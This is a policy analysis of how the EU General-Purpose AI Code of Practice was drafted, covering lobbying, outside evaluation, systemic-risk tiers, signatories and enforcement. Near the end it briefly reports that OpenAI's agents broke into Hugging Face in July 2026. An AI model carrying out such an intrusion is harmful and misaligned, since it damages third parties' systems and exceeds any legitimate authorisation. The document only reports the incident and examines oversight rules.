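The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a term the Act reserves for dangers specific to the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55, which the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) reproduces, requires the developer of such a model to:

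- test it with standardised, up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks to the EU;
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, a unit of the Commission;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from cyberattacks.

Article 55 doesn't specify how much risk is too much. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that the Act is a type of product safety law and relies heavily on European standards bodies to write operational rules. These bodies had no standards ready for general-purpose models, so the code was meant to substitute for them until they did.

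*Coded for Privileged Access* reports that negotiators weakened most of the binding duties on general-purpose AI during a 36-hour session in December 2023 and left important protections to a voluntary code. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, wrote the report with LobbyControl, a German group.

Signing the code is voluntary, but developers must comply with the EU AI Act whether or not they sign. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, signatories can use the code to show that they comply, while other developers must show it by other means. Under the code's own terms, however, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

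### Who could speak and who could decide

In September 2024 the Commission appointed thirteen chairs and vice-chairs to lead four working groups. Nine of them wrote the chapter on safety and security, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft. The Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025, about two months after the deadline in the Act.

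| | How they took part | Power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Chairs and vice-chairs | Led the groups and wrote the drafts | Chose the wording |
| Model developers | Comments, meetings and separate workshops | No vote, but could refuse to sign |
| Campaign groups, academics, rightsholders and other companies | Comments and meetings | No vote |
| Commission and AI Board (EU member states) | The Commission ran the process | Could accept or reject the code as adequate |

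Most participants had little chance to speak in the meetings. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, they submitted questions through an online platform and voted for the ones they wanted answered, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. They could not unmute themselves or send written comments during a meeting, and they could not vote on any part of the code.

Developers also had workshops with the chairs, the first on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft. American companies made up nearly half of those reportedly invited. Sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that other participants never received the minutes, despite a promise to share them. Campaign groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a human rights group, said the organisers told them that only minor changes were possible by then.

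Developers' strongest advantage was that the code needed their signatures. One campaigner told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" if the developers didn't sign. When Reporters Without Borders left in protest, the drafting continued. Other campaign groups stayed because they feared that leaving would make the code even weaker, although they worried that their presence made it look more legitimate. But the Act limited developers' bargaining power, because a company that refused to sign would still have the same legal duties.

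### External assessment

In a survey described in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), between 62 and 87 per cent of experts, depending on the type of risk, agreed that third-party audits of models before release would effectively reduce it. Ninety-eight per cent thought such audits were technically feasible.

The first draft called for "sufficient independent expert testing" before release. It also suggested that outsiders might review a developer's safety framework and the adequacy of its safeguards. The chairs asked participants who would be qualified to do this and when it might be unnecessary or counterproductive.

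The code's second draft included detailed terms for evaluators' access. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an unsigned industry paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, objected to giving evaluators "non-restrictive" access, computing power and engineering support whenever they asked. It argued that this went far beyond current practice. For assessments after release, it proposed that the code accept alternatives such as bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws.

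The final text, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is a compromise. It requires outside evaluators to test a model before release unless the model is at least about as safe as one the developer has already assessed, or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator after an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The requirement does not extend to outside review of the developer's framework.

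Evaluators still got much of what the industry paper had opposed. Developers must give them adequate time, computing power and engineering support, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. After release, developers must give some outside evaluators free access and normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. They also cannot retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. It is unclear whether OpenAI's embedded evaluators have equally strong rights to publish.

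The code also requires evaluators to be financially independent of the developer, a condition that California's legislators removed from SB 813. The code doesn't make clear whether a large fee would count as dependence.

### The list of systemic risks

The code names some risks that every signatory must assess. The list changed considerably during the drafting.

| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Final text, July 2025 |
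|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Listed | Listed |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Listed | Listed |
| Loss of human control over a model | Listed | Listed |
| AI that automates AI research | Listed separately | Covered partly under loss of control |
| Large-scale manipulation | Listed | Listed |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Listed | An example to consider |

The clearest evidence of industry influence concerns discrimination. The second draft of the code separated systemic risks from a weaker category of risks for developers to consider. Corporate Europe Observatory saw confidential lobby papers that Google and Microsoft had submitted to EU member states. Both companies argued, in identical words, that large-scale illegal discrimination belonged in the weaker category, and the third draft moved it there.

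The timing doesn't prove that the papers caused the change. The change also has a good legal argument behind it, because the Act defines systemic risks as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Discrimination isn't specific to those models, since a simple program that sorts job applications can discriminate too. But if thousands of employers use the same advanced model, one bias could affect applicants everywhere, which is much closer to the Act's idea of a risk that spreads at scale.

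Some of the legislators who negotiated the Act disagreed with the chairs. In March 2025 a group including Brando Benifei, who had led the Parliament's work on the Act, told the Commission of their "grave concern" that the drafts were weakening the law, as ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reports. Like the campaign groups, they had no power to restore the item. Under voting rules like the Forest Stewardship Council's, a majority of the social chamber would have had to approve the whole text.

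Signatories must also look for risks beyond the four main ones, and the code gives discrimination and risks to privacy, the environment and democratic processes as examples. But developers judge whether such a risk is systemic for their model. A developer with a commercial reason to overlook discrimination therefore has some room to do so.

### Signatories choose the acceptable level

The first draft asked each signatory to define severity tiers, including one at which the risk would be "intolerable" without safeguards. The chairs then asked participants what the tiers should be and whether a consensus was forming. They also planned to add key performance indicators to specify compliance in more detail. The industry paper objected to setting a percentage of engineering hours for risk assessment, which suggests that one proposal included this. By the third draft, the chairs had dropped all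 the indicators and sharpened the reporting duties instead, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

In the final text, the signatory sets the level of acceptable risk. For each of the four listed risks, it must:

1. Define measurable tiers based on what its models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached.
2. Explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable.
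3. Justify why this method keeps the risk acceptable.
4. Add a safety margin, in case the tests underestimate the model or the safeguards fail.
5. Continue developing, selling or using the model only if it judges the risk acceptable.

The code requires developers to define in advance how much risk they will accept, which improves on many of their own frameworks, which often leave the level unstated. A signatory can still update its framework if it records how and why it did so and gives the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it. CSET is therefore only partly right to argue that defining criteria in advance prevents developers from adjusting their tolerance when they want to release a model. The code also requires frameworks to be at least "state-of-the-art", which should discourage signatories from falling far behind the best methods, but a developer can measure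 a risk well and still accept too much of it.

Suppose that ten developers each accept a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that their models will enable a mass-casualty attack. Each can honestly report that its own risk is low. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one attack in a year is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.01, or about 1 in 100.

People exposed to an attack face the combined risk from all developers, but the code does not require anyone to add up those risks. Doing so may be impossible, because the code allows developers to express a risk in words such as "moderate" rather than numbers. American nuclear regulators, by contrast, published a numerical limit on the risk to people living near a reactor.

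Two other changes left the decision to continue more firmly with developers. Under the first draft, their frameworks had to specify when that decision would need input or authorisation from outsiders such as the AI Office. The final text mentions only input. The first draft also had developers send their safety reports to the AI Office before they made the decision. They can now send the report as late as the day of release, and sometimes they can send an interim version that day and the full report up to 15 business days later. However, one change reduced developers' discretion, as the final text dropped a provision that would have let them justify continuing with a cost-benefit analysis.

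There are reasons not to put a numerical limit on risk in the code. Scientists have no agreed way to calculate most of these risks, and the chairs, as unelected independent experts, would have had a weak claim to decide how many deaths Europeans should accept. A developer's claim is weaker still, because the developer profits from releasing the model. The Parliament or the Commission could have set the limit with more authority.

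The AI Office, a public authority, can still challenge a signatory's choice of tier, though only case by case and usually after the model is on sale. It receives the developer's framework and a detailed justification for each release, and could overrule the developer if it concludes that an excessively lenient tier breaches Article 55. Without a published level, developers cannot predict the Office's decision and the public cannot easily tell whether that decision was strict enough.

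### Privileged access and overreach

Complaints about industry's influence continued until the end of drafting. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access in the final weeks. The Commission had hired a consortium of consultants to support the drafting. One of them, Wavestone, had helped companies adopt Microsoft's AI tools and won a Microsoft partner award while working on the code. Another, the think tank CEPS, counted Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members.

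Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reports that campaign groups prepared a complaint about the consultants to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. People who dealt with the consultants said the firms organised meetings and summarised participants' comments. Those summaries could have influenced what the chairs noticed, but a business tie does not prove that the consultants favoured anyone. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told Corporate Europe Observatory that such ties do not automatically create a conflict of interest, although he thought they could be a problem for democratic representation.

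Google told the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed model developers. They did outnumber developers, but they did not have better access to the chairs. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper. Euronews (2025) reported that the American government's mission to the EU also sent a letter opposing the code. The mission represented none of the groups in the working groups, but it could put more diplomatic pressure on the Commission than any campaign group could.

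In their closing statement, the chairs of the safety chapter wrote that the text was the product of feedback from developers, civil society and independent experts, and that it had required "difficult trade-offs" and had to satisfy legal constraints. They still considered it the best framework of its kind in the world. They did not respond directly to the accusations of privileged access. They shared one of industry's concerns, that the rules might cover too many companies. They had assumed that 5 to 15 developers would be subject to the rules, but warned that hundreds of models could soon pass the Act's computing threshold.

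The drafts support part of each complaint. Developers had better access and won the change on discrimination and the removal of indicators, but they did not get rid of external testing. Corporate Europe Observatory published its investigation before the final text existed, so it could not consider the outcome. Small organisations would have found the process hard even if the meetings had been perfectly fair. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some participants praised how inclusive the process was but found its speed and technical difficulty to be barriers.

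### Who signed

The Commission published the first list of signatories on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties took effect. It named 26 companies, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By September 2026 the list had 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. No major Chinese developer was among them.

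Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories can expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. These benefits help explain why companies that had lobbied against parts of the code signed it anyway. The American government accused the European Commission of forcing them to sign.

Meta refused to sign the code. It argued that the code could harm AI innovation in Europe, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). Meta's models are still subject to the Act, so it must show compliance another way. The code went ahead anyway, which suggests that the chairs could have resisted any single developer's threat to leave. A joint refusal by Google, OpenAI and Microsoft would have been much more damaging.

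xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reports. It must demonstrate by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. xAI scores badly with every outside rater, so its signature is a reminder that signing shows what a company has promised, not how well it performs.

The public will learn less from the code than the AI Office will. Signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can leave out commercially sensitive information.

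### Enforcement since August 2026

For a year, the duties applied to developers but the Commission could not enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

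As of 9 September 2026, the European Commission's official page on the code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, mentioned no requests for information and no findings about any company. Five weeks is a short time for an investigation, and the Commission can send a request without announcing it. The page still presented the July 2025 text as the current code. The chairs had recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, and a way to make emergency changes.

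Signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the code consistently. Many practical questions about the code's meaning will probably come up there, such as how long a developer must search for an outside evaluator. No similar forum for campaign groups or academics appears on the Commission's page, although both took part in drafting the code.

A signatory to the code must report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days of learning that its model was involved. OpenAI has signed the code, and its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Whether the code required a report depends on which models the agents used and whether the attack met the Act's definition of a serious incident. If OpenAI sells Astra in the EU, the AI Office should also have OpenAI's justification for releasing a model at the Critical level, which it could compare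 with what the company has told the public.

The code's chairs supported a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and urged the Commission to recruit as aggressively as Britain's AI Security Institute, which pays technical staff far more than usual government salaries. Without enough specialists, the office would be unable to question the long technical reports it receives from developers.

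### The committee that writes the Act's standards

The code is meant to apply only until European standards replace it. JTC 21, a committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, is writing technical standards for the Act. It has so far concentrated on high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, rather than on frontier models.

In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory found that 55 per cent of the 143 standards committee members it counted came from companies or consultancies and 9 per cent from civil society. National standards bodies vote on the finished standards, while European organisations representing consumers and workers can take part but cannot vote. Moving from the code to formal standards would therefore introduce a vote that excludes the people exposed to the risks.

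The formal standards process would probably also be slower. In 2023 the Commission asked for standards for high-risk AI systems by April 2025, but the committee missed the deadline. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC let some drafts skip the usual final vote if they passed an earlier one, hoping to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. The code's chairs could settle its wording without a vote, and they finished in about nine months.
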